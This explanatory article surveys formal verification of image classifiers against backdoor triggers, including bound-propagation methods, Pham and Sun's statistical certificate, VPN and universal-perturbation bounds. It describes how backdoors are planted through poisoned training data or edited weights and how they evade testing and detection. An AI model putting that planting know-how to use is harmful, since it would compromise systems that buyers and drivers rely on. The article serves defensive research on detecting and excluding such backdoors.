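# Formal verification of neural networks against backdoor triggers: what can and cannot be proved

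## What is a backdoor trigger, and what would it mean to prove that a network has none?

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker has planted in a neural network. The network handles ordinary inputs normally, but when an input carries a certain mark, called the trigger, it produces the output the attacker chose. The trigger can be a few pixels in the corner of a photograph or a sticker on a road sign. Most defences are heuristic. They search the network or its training data for signs of tampering, but finding none does not prove that the network has no backdoor.

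Formal verification treats the trained network as a mathematical function and tries to prove a statement about it for every input in a stated set, including inputs nobody has tested. For backdoors, the statement would be that no trigger exists. What that proves depends on how "trigger" is defined, because a network can have no triggers under one definition and many under another.

### The network and the attack

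Verification research mostly deals with classifiers of a simple kind. Take a picture from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. It has 28 × 28 grey pixels, so it amounts to 784 numbers, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The first layer of the network multiplies these numbers by a matrix of weights, adds a constant (a bias) to each result, and passes each result through a fixed simple function. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

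ReLU(z) = max(z, 0)

The ReLU function leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The next layer repeats the process on the first layer's results, and so on. Because results only move forward, this is called a feedforward network. The last layer produces one score per label, ten for digits, and the label with the highest score is the network's answer. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed, so the trained network is an ordinary function from 784 numbers to ten.

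A ReLU unit either passes its input on or blocks it. Once the state of every unit is fixed, the network is a single linear function, so a ReLU network is made of many linear pieces joined where some unit switches state. Nearly all the proof methods below use this structure.

The standard way to plant a backdoor is data poisoning, which means altering part of the training data. Pham and Sun (2022), in *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, took a fifth of the MNIST training images, added a white 3 × 3 pixel square to one corner of each, gave them a randomly chosen target label, and trained a network from scratch on the altered and clean images together. In this data, the white square predicts the target label more reliably than any pen stroke predicts a digit, so the network learns that rule along with the ordinary ones. Sun, Usman and colleagues (2022), in *VPN*, ran the same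 attack with the square at the bottom right and 7 as the target. The four digit classifiers trained this way labelled between 92.0% and 98.7% of clean test images correctly, and labelled between 98.9% and 99.9% of the stamped images as 7.

An attacker with access to the trained network can insert a backdoor without tampering with the training data. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, wrote backdoors directly into the weights. Their attacks succeeded more than 96% of the time across four datasets and four network designs, and evaded many existing detection and removal methods. Garg and Goel (2020), in *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?*, limited how far each weight could move, then searched within that limit for weights that preserved the network's predictions on ordinary inputs but gave the attacker's chosen output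 when the trigger was present. For several applications, a very small average change was enough. Inspecting the training data would not reveal either kind of backdoor, because the data are clean.

Accuracy on clean test images does not reveal a backdoor. In *BadNets* (2017), the paper that introduced the attack, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained a digit classifier to read each digit as the next one up when the image had a bright mark in its bottom right corner. The backdoored network got 0.48% of clean test images wrong and the honestly trained one got 0.50% wrong, so a buyer going by test accuracy would have picked the backdoored network. On marked images, that network gave the attacker's label 99.44% of the time.

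Gu and colleagues had checked that the bottom right corner is dark in the clean images. No test image carries the mark, so the test doesn't measure how the network responds to it. Two networks can agree on every test image but disagree on every marked one, and adding more clean images doesn't change this. A tester can't try every mark either, because with 256 grey levels, a 3 × 3 patch can take 256⁹ forms, about 4.7 × 10²¹, at each of 676 positions.

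### One image, or one trigger for all of them

Verification tools for neural networks grew up around a different worry, namely that a tiny change to a single image can flip its label. The property that excludes this is local robustness. Fix an image x and choose a set D(x) of allowed altered versions of it, for instance all images in which no pixel differs from x by more than some small ε. The network is locally robust at x if

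for every x′ in D(x): label(x′) = label(x).

This is essentially the robustness problem that *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) takes as a verifier's standard task.

A backdoor calls for another sentence. Write x[τ] for the image x with the pixel values τ written over a fixed region, such as one corner. A trigger of this form, with fixed values over a fixed region of every image, is a patch trigger. Let X be a population of images. A patch trigger that always works exists if

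there is a τ such that, for every x in X: label(x[τ]) = target.

A network has no trigger when that statement is false. In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) puts the question in the same form, "there is" followed by "for every", with τ drawn from a finite list of values. Wurm proves that answering it is harder in the worst case than certifying robustness.

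The order of the two phrases matters. Swapping them gives "for every x there is a τ", which lets the attacker choose a different patch for each image, an attack that many networks without a backdoor are vulnerable to.

A toy network shows how far apart the two can lie. Let an image consist of two pixels, t and s. The attacker may overwrite t and cannot touch s. The network computes a target score of

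ReLU(t − s) + ReLU(s − t),

which is simply the distance between the two pixels, and a rival label has a constant score of 0.6. Image A is all black (t = 0, s = 0) and image B all white (t = 1, s = 1). Both have a target score of 0, so both get the rival label. Setting t to 1 raises A's target score to 1, and the attack succeeds. Setting t to 0 does the same for B. Each image, taken separately, is attackable, and the network is locally robust at neither if D(x) allows free rewriting of t.

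However, no single trigger attacks both images. For a given t, the target score is t on image A and 1 − t on image B, and an attack succeeds only if the score is above 0.6. Attacking A therefore requires t above 0.6, while attacking B requires t below 0.4, and no t meets both conditions. A verifier that checked each image separately would find an attack on each, so it has to consider the two conditions together to prove that no trigger works on both.

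A universal perturbation is a single small change that fools a network on many images. *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* (Banerjee and Singh, 2024) argues that precise proofs about such perturbations require reasoning about several runs of the network together, whereas most verifiers consider only one run.

If no patch turns image A into the target, then no trigger works on every image in a population that contains A. An ordinary robustness tool can therefore sometimes rule out a trigger without reasoning about the images jointly, provided that D(x) includes the patches in question. A small ε is not enough, because painting a black nine-pixel corner white changes each of those pixels by the largest possible amount. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) likewise states that certified robustness protects against backdoors that behave like small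 universal perturbations, but not against those that react to a physical object or a feature of the scene.

### How often the trigger has to work

Real triggers miss now and then, and sometimes the planting itself fails. When Pham and Sun tried to poison 45 digit networks, the attack did not take in 12 of them. Some of these gave every image the target label, and on the others the white square worked for fewer than 80% of the images. A proof that no trigger works on all images would therefore be of little use against an attacker content with 95%. Hence the success rate: the share of inputs, drawn from a stated population, that get the target label once the trigger is added. The property worth proving is that

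there is no τ for which the share of x in X with label(x[τ]) = target is θ or more.

In the toy example, the trigger t = 1 has a success rate of one half, so the network has a trigger at θ = 0.5 but none at θ = 0.9. Sun and colleagues express the same allowance as a count, k, of test images on which the trigger may fail. For a test set of n images, this amounts to θ = 1 − k/n. Local robustness helps here too, because no trigger can reach θ if more than a fraction 1 − θ of the images are each safe against every patch.

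The definition has to specify the population of inputs as carefully as the threshold. In a balanced set of digits, about a tenth of the images already have the target label, so a patch that does nothing would score about 10%. Pham and Sun exclude such images from their experiments. Less obviously, the claim that no trigger works on every input becomes weaker as the set of inputs grows. In Wurm's formulation, the inputs can include every possible image. In that case, a white square that works on every handwritten digit but fails on one image of random static would not count as a trigger. Somebody buying a digit reader wants the claim to be about digits, with θ somewhat below 1.

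Research on universal perturbations uses a close cousin of the success rate. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (2024) scores a perturbation u by

p(u) = P[ f(x + u) ≠ f(x) ],

the probability that adding u to a random image x alters its label. This counts any altered label, where a backdoor aims at a particular one, and it adds u to the pixels instead of writing over them. A bound on p(u) for all small u is thus a real guarantee, but for a different class of changes than patches.

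These formulas describe only the function a network computes, without reference to an attacker or the network's history, so a network that nobody tampered with can still violate trigger absence by accident. Pham and Sun's search found triggers in one such network. We cannot tell a planted trigger from an accidental one using the formula alone. This hardly matters to a buyer, because an attacker who finds an accidental trigger can use it just as well.

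### How a verifier reaches its answer

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network has a stated property for every input in a stated set. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) puts all such questions into one form by adding a final layer that reduces the property to a single number. The verifier then tries to prove that this number is positive for every input in the set. For one image attacked with a patch, the number is the highest score among the other labels minus the target label's score. If it is positive for every possible patch value, the attack fails on that image.

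Finding the smallest margin is a minimisation problem, but gradient descent, the usual training method, cannot prove that it has found the minimum because it can stop at a local minimum that is not the lowest. A verifier instead looks for a lower bound on the true minimum, and methods differ in how they compute it.

One pixel is enough to see them at work. Let the trigger be a single pixel t, free to take any value in [0, 1], on an image whose other pixels stay as they are. Suppose the target score comes out as

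ReLU(t) − ReLU(t − 0.2)

and the rival score as 0.5. While t is below 0.2 the target score equals t. Above that the two terms grow at the same rate and the score stays at 0.2. Its true maximum is 0.2, well short of 0.5, and the attack fails for every value of t.

**Interval bound propagation** is the method that needs the least computation. It carries a lower and an upper bound on each unit's value through the network, layer by layer. In this example, ReLU(t) lies in [0, 1]. The input of the other unit, t − 0.2, lies in [−0.2, 0.8], so its output lies in [0, 0.8]. To find the largest possible difference, the method subtracts the lowest value of the second output from the highest value of the first, which gives 1 − 0 = 1. Since 1 exceeds 0.5, the method cannot exclude an attack and returns "unknown".

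The network can't actually reach the figure of 1, because t would have to be 1 in one term and at most 0.2 in the other. Interval arithmetic gives this figure because it keeps a range for each unit but discards the fact that both units take the same pixel as input. The result is an over-approximation, a set that contains every output the network can produce and possibly others. If the whole set is below the rival score, so is every output of the network; otherwise, the check is inconclusive.

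**Branch and bound.** When the bounds settle nothing, a verifier can split the problem into cases and bound each case separately. It drops the cases that come out safe and splits the rest again. The natural place to cut here is t = 0.2, where the second unit switches from blocking to passing. On the left piece, [0, 0.2], the second unit gives 0 and the score is at most 0.2. On the right piece, [0.2, 1], plain intervals still yield 1 − 0 = 1, so the cut has gained nothing there. But on that piece both units are passing, and a verifier that keeps them as expressions in t can subtract one from the other:

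t − (t − 0.2) = 0.2

The score is at most 0.2 on both pieces, and that is a proof.

Splitting the input range into smaller pieces and using plain intervals on each would also have worked. On a piece [a, b] to the right of 0.2, plain intervals give a maximum of b − (a − 0.2), which is 0.2 plus the width of the piece. Any piece narrower than 0.3 is therefore safe, and three equal pieces cover the range from 0.2 to 1. This is easy for one pixel, but for a small square of nine pixels, cutting each pixel's range into just four pieces makes 262,144 boxes. Bunel and colleagues found a similar pattern in their experiments. Splitting the input range did very well on small problems with few inputs, but convolutional image networks required splitting on the states of the ReLU units. The number of cases can grow exponentially there too, since n undecided units can produce 2ⁿ combinations.

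**Linear bounds.** Most current tools enclose each unit's output between straight lines, which keeps some of the relation between units from the start. Suppose a ReLU unit's input z can range from a negative l to a positive u. Its output is then at least 0, at least z, and at most u(z − l)/(u − l), which is the line joining the two ends of the curve. In the example, z is t − 0.2, with l = −0.2 and u = 0.8, so the upper line is 0.8t. Subtracting these bounds from ReLU(t), which equals t on this range, puts the target score between 0.2t and 0.2.

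So linear bounds prove the example without splitting, but they do not always work this well. The result depends on which lines the tool keeps. A tool that keeps only one lower line per unit, and chooses 0 rather than z, gets a maximum of 1 again. In a deep network, the gaps between the lines and the true curves also build up from layer to layer, and splitting becomes necessary again.

**Exact encodings.** A verifier can also hand the whole question to a general-purpose solver. Mixed-integer programming, which handles linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers, represents each undecided ReLU by a switch δ that is either 0 or 1. With v for the output of the second unit, the example becomes

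- v ≥ 0 and v ≥ t − 0.2
- v ≤ 0.8δ and v ≤ t − 0.2 + 0.2(1 − δ)
- t − v ≥ 0.5, the condition for a successful attack

If δ = 0, then v is 0 and t is at most 0.2, so t − v is less than 0.5. If δ = 1, then v is t − 0.2, so t − v is 0.2, which is also less than 0.5. The constraints therefore have no solution, so no value of t attacks the image.

Solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which combine logical case distinctions with arithmetic, offer another way to handle the same constraints. Reluplex, an early SMT solver for ReLU networks, keeps a provisional value for every variable. It repairs violated linear constraints first, then violated ReLU constraints. If it has to repair a unit too often, it treats the unit's two states as separate cases. Another solver, Planet, fixes the states of the units one by one and checks after each whether a linear relaxation still has a solution.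 Bunel and colleagues showed that both are forms of branch and bound. Current tools combine these techniques. According to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the verifier α,β-CROWN computes linear bounds on graphics processors inside a branch-and-bound search, and adds a mixed-integer formulation for smaller networks.

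### What the answers are worth

A verifier returns one of three answers. "Proved" means the property holds for every input in the set. "Refuted" means the verifier has found a counterexample, which for trigger absence is an actual trigger. "Unknown" means the verifier could do neither, for example because its bounds were too loose or its search ran out of time. This answer is not evidence of a backdoor, since in the one-pixel example interval bounds gave "unknown" for a network on which the attack cannot succeed.

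Anyone can check a refutation by running the network on the counterexample. A proof is harder to check, so its value depends on the verifier being sound, meaning that it never declares a false property proved. Methods built on over-approximation are sound by construction because the computed set contains all the true outputs. The annual competition's scoring reflects how serious an error is. Kaulen and colleagues report that it awards 10 points for a correct answer and none for "unknown", and deducts 150 for a wrong one.

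A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it proves every true property and refutes every false one. Interval and linear bounds alone are incomplete, so they can fail to prove a property that holds. *FAME* (2026), a paper about explaining network decisions, calls this a "don't know" state. Adding the splitting step makes such a method complete, as *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) explains. Exact encodings are also complete for ReLU networks. The definition sets no time limit, however, and on a large network a complete verifier may in practice time out on every property it checks.

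Soundness and completeness are independent of each other. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound because it never makes a false claim. Szász and colleagues require only that a complete verifier prove every true property, and they note that a plain search for attacks meets this definition if it answers "true" whenever it finds none. Such a search answers "true" for every true property, but also for false ones when it fails to find an attack that exists. Papers use "complete" in different ways, so it helps to check a paper's definition before relying on the term.

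### Three guarantees a buyer might ask for

Somebody who buys a trained network, or a machine with one inside, could mean several things by asking for proof against backdoors.

The definitions above correspond most closely to a certificate for the network itself, which states that this network, with these weights, has no trigger of a stated class that reaches a success rate of θ on a stated population. The certificate includes the conditions of the proof and, if the proof relied on sampling, its probability of error. It applies however a backdoor might have been introduced, including through poisoned data or edited weights, but only to the exact weights that were checked. A buyer who retrains the network for a new task needs a new proof, because a backdoor can survive retraining. Gu and colleagues retrained a backdoored classifier of American traffic signs on clean Swedish ones, and its accuracy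 still dropped from 74.9% to 61.6% when the trigger was present. Even without retraining, the proof usually assumes exact arithmetic on real numbers, whereas an actual computer rounds them.

A different kind of guarantee concerns training. If an attacker altered no more than a certain number of training examples, the network's answer on a given input is guaranteed to be the same as it would have been without the changes. The proof is about the training procedure and the dataset, and it typically certifies one input at a time. Pham and Sun describe an early result of this kind by Wang and colleagues, which covered triggers of two pixels on a two-layer network with two labels.

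Such a guarantee is useful to buyers who train their own network on data gathered from strangers. It is worthless if the trainer is the attacker, as in the outsourcing case Gu and colleagues considered, because a dishonest trainer can change the weights directly after the certified procedure has finished. The guarantee also holds only up to a set number of altered examples. The white-square attack altered a fifth of the training set, so a guarantee against a few dozen bad images would not have covered it.

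The last kind of guarantee is that the vehicle stays safe whatever the network outputs, so it depends on the rest of the vehicle, not the network. Gu and colleagues' best-known demonstration was a traffic-sign network that classified a stop sign with a yellow square on it as a speed limit sign, which could send a car straight through a junction. If another part of the car is certain to brake there, perhaps because it uses a map, the misclassification does no harm, and nobody has to find or even define the trigger. This guarantee is stronger than the closed-loop analysis that some verifiers offer, such as CORA in the 2025 competition. Closed-loop analysis covers a network together with the system it controls, so it still requires analysing the network.

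Many designs cannot guarantee safety for every possible network output. If the camera is the car's only source of information about the stop sign, the rest of the system cannot correct a wrong label, and the only controller that is safe for every possible output is one that treats every junction as though it had a stop sign. Designers who want the car to stop less often have to assume something about the network's outputs, such as a limit on the size of its errors, and a trigger is an input chosen to break that assumption.

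## How can a trained image classifier be proved free of patch triggers?

A proof that a classifier has no patch trigger must cover every choice of pixel values at every position, and many images at once. Pham and Sun present their 2022 method as the first to verify formally that a network is safe from backdoor attacks. Its inner procedure takes a small set of images and tries to prove that no single patch gives all of them the target label. Its outer procedure repeats this on randomly chosen sets and converts the results into a claim about a trigger's success rate.

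### Excluding a shared patch on a few images

The inner procedure takes a target label, a 3 × 3 pixel patch shape and K digit images, and goes through the possible patch positions one at a time. At each position, it treats the nine patch pixels as unknowns, each of which can take any value between 0 and 1. All K images share the same nine unknowns, and each image keeps its own values for the other 775 pixels.

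For each image, the procedure then propagates linear bounds through the network with DeepPoly, which bounds every unit by two linear expressions and two numbers. This gives linear inequalities connecting the nine unknowns to the ten output scores. Adding the condition that the target's score exceeds the other nine gives a constraint φᵢ for image i. Every patch that attacks image i satisfies φᵢ, but some patches that do not attack it may also satisfy φᵢ because the bounds over-approximate.

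The procedure joins the constraints,

φ = φ₁ and φ₂ and … and φ_K,

and passes φ to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver. If φ has no solution, no patch at that position attacks all K images.

In the two-pixel network from the previous section, where the attacker can overwrite only the pixel t, the constraint is t > 0.6 for the black image and 1 − t > 0.6 for the white one. Each constraint has solutions, but no value of t satisfies both.

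Calling a solver for every patch position would be slow, so Pham and Sun run a faster check first. If the upper bound on the target label's score is no higher than the lower bound on some other label's score, no patch at this position can make the classifier output the target label for the image. The procedure then rules out the position without analysing the remaining images, since one resistant image is enough. The resistant image can be different for each position.

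A solution to φ may be an artefact of loose bounds, so the procedure tests the patch by running the network. If the patch fails, a numerical search looks for one that works by minimising the shortfall in the target's score, summed over the K images. If either step produces a patch that works on all K images, the procedure returns it as a counterexample. Otherwise, the position remains undecided. The procedure still tries the other positions, since one of them may yield a counterexample, but it can no longer return "safe" for this set of images, because that requires excluding every position.

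### From a few images to a success rate

Running the inner procedure on one large fixed set of images would give only a weak guarantee. A "safe" result on 100 images rules out only triggers that work on all 100. A planted trigger that works on 99% of images has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of working on every image in such a set. In the other 63% of cases, the trigger fails on at least one image, and even a perfect verifier could correctly return "safe" although the network is backdoored.

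The outer procedure avoids this by drawing many small sets at random. Suppose a trigger τ has success rate θ, and draw K images independently from the population. Then

P(τ attacks all K images) = θ^K.

Whenever τ attacks all K, an attack on the set exists. Other patches may also attack the set, which can only raise the chance, so

P(some patch attacks all K) ≥ θ^K, and P(no patch attacks all K) ≤ 1 − θ^K.

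The inner procedure is sound, meaning it returns "safe" only when no attack on the set exists. So if the network has a trigger with a success rate of at least θ, the long-run share of "safe" draws cannot exceed 1 − θ^K. A share clearly above that value is evidence that no such trigger exists.

A low share is not evidence of a trigger, because the bounds may be too loose or different patches may work on different handfuls. The outer procedure then returns "unknown". Whenever the inner procedure produces a patch, the outer one also measures the patch's success rate on the whole test set and reports a trigger if the rate reaches θ.

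How many draws are enough? Pham and Sun use a sequential probability ratio test, which weighs the evidence after each draw and stops once there is enough of it. The test compares two values on either side of the threshold, separated from it by a small margin δ:

p₀ = 1 − θ^K + δ and p₁ = 1 − θ^K − δ.

After n draws, of which z came out "safe", it computes how much better the results fit p₁ than p₀:

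R = (p₁/p₀)^z × ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))^(n − z).

The test accepts that the trigger is absent when R falls to β/(1 − α), and stops without accepting when R rises to (1 − β)/α. Here β is the tolerated risk of accepting wrongly, and α is the tolerated risk of wrongly stopping without accepting.

Pham and Sun's worked example is a network with three hidden layers of ten ReLU units, with θ = 0.9, K = 5 and α = β = δ = 0.01. The threshold is 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.4095, so p₀ is 0.4195 and p₁ is 0.3995. Each "safe" draw multiplies R by 0.3995/0.4195, or about 0.952. R starts at 1 and has to fall to 0.01/0.99, or about 0.0101. It is still slightly above that value after 94 safe draws and falls below it after 95, which is the number of rounds the paper reports for target label 0.

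Some labels took longer. Label 8 needed 98 rounds, label 3 needed 100, label 5 needed 117 and label 2 needed 188. Each draw not proved safe multiplies R by about 1.034, so these totals imply 2, 3, 13 and 55 such draws, respectively. For label 2, the inner procedure failed on nearly three draws in ten, but the certificate still went through because the 71% success rate is far above 41%. The statistical test can therefore tolerate fairly loose bounds.

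The 1% risk of wrong acceptance applies when the true share of "safe" draws is at or below p₁, and a trigger guarantees this only if its success rate is at least 90.3%. For a trigger at exactly 90%, the share can lie midway between the two values the test compares, and the test can then wrongly accept about half the time. This matters little for typical planted triggers. One that works on 99% of images leaves at most 4.9% of draws safe, so the risk of wrong acceptance is far below 1%. The 1% risk also applies to each label separately, so ten certificates have a combined risk of up to 10% that at least one is wrong.

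Choosing K involves a trade-off. With K = 1, the inner procedure nearly always finds an attack, because it is easy to find a patch that fools the classifier on one image. A large K makes each draw easier to prove safe, but the threshold moves towards 1 and the test needs more draws. Lowering θ also moves the threshold towards 1. The table gives the threshold and the smallest possible number of draws, computed with α, β and δ all set to 0.01, alongside the run times that Pham and Sun measured, averaged over the ten target labels.

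| θ | K | Threshold | Fewest draws | ReLU, 3 layers of 10 | ReLU, 5 layers of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 0.410 | 95 | 31 min 31 s | 341 min 36 s |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.651 | 150 | 46 min 39 s | 493 min 30 s |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.672 | 155 | 55 min 44 s | 551 min 40 s |
| 0.8 | 10 | 0.893 | 206 | 68 min 54 s | 600 min (time limit) |

For the smaller network, run time grows roughly in proportion to the number of draws. Excluding weaker triggers therefore takes longer, but an attacker might be satisfied with a trigger that works four times in five.

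### What it costs and what it has proved

In each of the 95 draws, the procedure has to exclude all 676 positions of the patch (26 across by 26 down), and each exclusion takes at least one image analysis. That makes at least 64,220 analyses for one target label and 642,200 for ten. These minimums assume that analysing the first image is always enough to exclude a position. If all five images need analysing at every position, the total for ten labels is about 3.2 million.

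According to Pham and Sun, the time for one analysis also rises with the square of the number of layers and the cube of the width of the widest layer. Larger images add more positions for the patch. On a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, the same small patch has 49,284 positions.

Their first experiment used only the inner procedure. For each of 51 digit classifiers trained on clean data and each of ten target labels, they tried to prove that no single 3 × 3 patch succeeds on all of the first 100 test images, excluding images that the network misread or that already had the target label. They proved this in 455 of the 510 cases. The proofs covered six larger benchmark networks, three of them convolutional and one with layers of 1,024 units. Checking took between 14 seconds and just under six hours for each of the 45 small networks on a 16-core machine, and almost four hours for the slowest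 of the larger ones.

In the 55 tasks that failed, there may be a trigger the search missed, or the bounds may be too loose. Networks built with tanh, a smooth S-shaped function used in place of ReLU, failed more often and took roughly ten times as long. Pham and Sun attribute these failures to DeepPoly's less precise bounds for tanh.

The full statistical claim was much harder to obtain. The full test covered six of the small networks, with the four settings in the table and ten labels, for 240 tasks in all. The time limit per task was two hours for networks with three hidden layers and ten hours for those with five. With θ = 0.9 and K = 5, the method certified all ten labels for three of the networks and nine of ten for a fourth. Every task on the tanh network with five layers of 50 units ran out of time, since the average was exactly ten hours in every setting. At θ = 0.8, so did every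 task on the sigmoid network of the same size. The largest networks with a complete certificate have 250 hidden units. The six benchmark networks never went through the full test because it would have taken too much computing.

In a separate experiment, Pham and Sun used the 45 networks they had poisoned with a white square. They searched for triggers only in the 33 networks that passed their filter for a working backdoor, and recovered one from each, in 50 seconds on average. Every recovered trigger was exactly the planted square.

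The result is encouraging, but the test was favourable because the trigger search received only images on which the white square was already known to work. Nobody ran the full statistical procedure on the poisoned networks to see whether it would withhold a certificate, so confidence that it would comes only from the proof.

### What the certificate depends on

A certificate of this kind covers one target label, one patch shape, one population of images and one success rate, with a stated risk of error, and each of these can matter to a buyer.

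The population in the experiments was the MNIST test set of 10,000 images, so the statistical argument applies to other images only as far as the test set is a fair sample of them. A certificate can also miss a backdoor that works only on images with one particular label, such as the attack Gu and colleagues described. On a balanced set of digits, a trigger that works only on the 4s has a success rate of about 10%, so a certificate at θ = 0.9 doesn't exclude it. Pham and Sun point out that one can run the method on the images with that label alone, which gives a separate certificate for that population.

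For triggers of irregular shape, Pham and Sun suggest verifying a square large enough to cover them, and state that the method stays sound. This is true if, at each position, at least one image resists every patch. It can fail if the proof depends on combining the images, because a square patch sets all its pixels to the same values in every image, while a smaller trigger leaves some of those pixels unchanged.

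A proof that no trigger of one size exists does not rule out a smaller trigger. Suppose a network computes a target score of t − |u − v| from pixels t, u and v, and a rival score of 0.5. Suppose also that it is tested on two images, one with u = v = 0 and the other with u = v = 1. Setting t to 1 attacks both images, so the network has a one-pixel trigger. But a patch that covers both t and u must set u below 0.5 to attack the first image and above 0.5 to attack the second, so no two-pixel trigger exists for that patch. In the corner of a digit image, where the background is nearly always black, a large patch can usually reproduce the effect of a smaller one by setting the extra pixels to black. For photographs, a buyer should ask for a separate proof for each patch shape.

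### VPN, a search built on existing verifiers

In the same year, Sun and colleagues presented VPN, a method that needs no new verifier. It takes a finite set of correctly classified test images and allows a trigger to miss, meaning fail to produce the target label, on up to k of them. VPN picks one image, one patch position and one target label, then uses an ordinary solver to search for patch pixel values that give the image that label. If the solver finds some, VPN stamps the patch on every other image in the set and counts the misses. If there are at most k, the patch is a trigger. Otherwise, VPN adds a constraint that excludes those exact values and calls the solver again.

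VPN proves that no trigger exists by counting the images on which any trigger must fail. If it checks every position and label for an image and finds no trigger, then any trigger must fail on that image. Once it has found k + 1 such images, any trigger would exceed the k failures allowed, so none exists. The proof involves no sampling and no probability of error, but it holds only for the chosen images.

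However, VPN is slow to rule out all the patches that attack an image, because it excludes only one set of pixel values at a time. In the two-pixel network, the solver might attack the black image with t = 0.7. VPN would exclude this value because it fails on the white image, but the solver could then return 0.71, 0.72 and so on without end. Pixels in actual images have a finite number of combinations, but far too many to exclude one by one. In practice, VPN can rule out every patch for an image only if almost none attack it, whereas Pham and Sun's joint constraint settles the two-pixel case in a single step.

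VPN has a time limit to keep the search finite, but its pseudocode handles timeouts incorrectly. The function returns "invalid" both when the solver has proved that no values remain and when time runs out. The main loop treats both cases as proof that no trigger works on the image.

Suppose that a network has a planted white square that works on every image, and that many other patches attack the image under test but fail on the rest. The solver may return those other patches one after another until the time limit. VPN then counts the image as exhausted, although the white square would have attacked it. If this happens on k + 1 images, VPN declares a backdoored network free of poisoning. A sound version has to record timeouts separately from proofs and count an image only if every call for it ended in a proof. Otherwise the answer is "unknown". Pham and Sun's inner procedure makes this distinction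 with a flag that blocks the answer "safe" if any position is undecided.

The experiments did not test VPN's absence claim either. On digits, Sun and colleagues used 16 images and set k to 15, so a patch that worked on a single image was enough to stop the search. This makes the search an ordinary attack on one image, and the results are the triggers it found. The solver was Marabou, an SMT-based verifier, with a limit of 1,800 seconds, and the networks were two poisoned classifiers with ten layers of 10 and 20 units.

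The four triggers that the paper shows worked on 94.7% to 96.7% of test images on the networks they came from, although VPN had only required them to work on one image. They did not necessarily match the planted square in values or position. The same stopping rule also produced triggers on networks trained on clean data, but these had lower success rates.

For networks too large for the solver, Sun and colleagues train a small network on the same data, search it for triggers, and test those triggers on the large network. The four triggers found for digit images worked on between 39.9% and 81.1% of images when tested on two poisoned convolutional networks, the larger with 746,138 parameters.

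They repeated this with German traffic signs, using the verifier nnenum because Marabou could not handle the networks. The poisoned images had a Firefox logo in the top left corner, and the target label was "turn right", one of 43. On a network with 139,515 parameters, nnenum took 5,108 seconds to find a trigger that worked on just over 30% of test images, whereas the planted logo worked on all of them. The trigger nnenum found worked on 60% of test images on a second network with 494,251 parameters.

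Transfer is a reasonable way to find triggers, because anyone can confirm the result by running the large network. It cannot prove that triggers are absent, because the large network may have learned a rule that the small one did not, and a proof about the small network doesn't apply to the large one. The approach also relies on the poisoned training data. If an attacker writes the backdoor directly into the weights, as Hong and colleagues did, a small network trained on the clean data will not contain it. Sun and colleagues mention, but did not carry out, a sounder method that builds an abstract network over-approximating the large one and refines it step by step.

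### Bounding how many images one change can fool

Both 2022 methods give a yes-or-no answer at a chosen success rate. In *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2023) instead compute a guaranteed minimum accuracy for a batch of images. Adding the same perturbation δ to every image cannot push the network's accuracy below this minimum, as long as δ changes no pixel by more than ε.

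They begin with linear bounds, as DeepPoly does. For each image i and each wrong label j, the correct label leads by at least

aᵢⱼ · δ + bᵢⱼ,

an expression in which δ is the same for all images. A variable qᵢ, either 0 or 1, then records whether all these leads are positive for image i. A mixed-integer program searches for the δ that makes the average of the qᵢ as small as possible. The number of whole-number variables grows with the number of images and labels but not with the size of the network, so the program remains solvable where an exact encoding would not be.

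Treating δ as shared improves the result. On the small convolutional digit network, with ε = 8/255, checking each image separately guaranteed an average accuracy of 52.3%, while the joint program guaranteed 63.3%. On the largest of the three digit networks, both methods guaranteed 0% because the linear bounds were too loose.

To get from a batch to the whole population, Zeng and colleagues subtract a correction t that depends on the number of images n and on the accepted risk of error ξ. It is the solution of

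(1 + 4t) ln(1 + 4t) − 4t = (4/n) ln(1/ξ).

For a 10% risk, the correction is about 11.5 percentage points with 100 images and 3.5 with 1,000. In the paper's example with 1,000 images and ε = 6/255, accuracy over the population stays above 84.73% with at least 90% confidence. Therefore, no perturbation of that size, including a backdoor trigger, causes the classifier to mislabel more than 15.27% of images.

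Zeng and colleagues found no difference in certified accuracy between poisoned and clean networks when the trigger was the bright BadNets patch. That patch changes pixels by as much as 255/255, and an ε that large lets the attacker rewrite the whole image. The networks did differ for a faint trigger that changed no pixel by more than 5/255. The poisoned network's certified accuracy collapsed before ε reached that size, while the same network trained on clean data held up better. Zeng and colleagues also describe a way to expose a patch backdoor by training on the suspect data with a method that hardens the network against small changes, then looking for a label with unusually high certified accuracy. That label may be the attacker's target, but the test cannot prove that a backdoor is absent.

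Banerjee and Singh tightened these bounds in a system called RACoon. Suppose that linear bounds are available for several images. Let aᵢ be the bound on image i's lead when δ is zero, and Lᵢⱼ the amount by which pixel j moves it. Choose weights λᵢ that are not negative and add up to 1. The weighted average of the leads is then at least

G = Σᵢ λᵢaᵢ − ε Σⱼ |Σᵢ λᵢLᵢⱼ|

for every allowed δ. If G is positive, at least one image keeps its label whatever δ is, so no perturbation fools them all.

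The two-pixel network shows where the gain comes from. If t is measured as a change of up to 0.5 from mid-grey, then ε = 0.5, the black image's lead is 0.1 minus the change, and the white image's lead is 0.1 plus the change. Considered separately, each lead can fall to −0.4. With equal weights, the two effects cancel inside the absolute value and G is 0.1, which proves that no value of t attacks both images.

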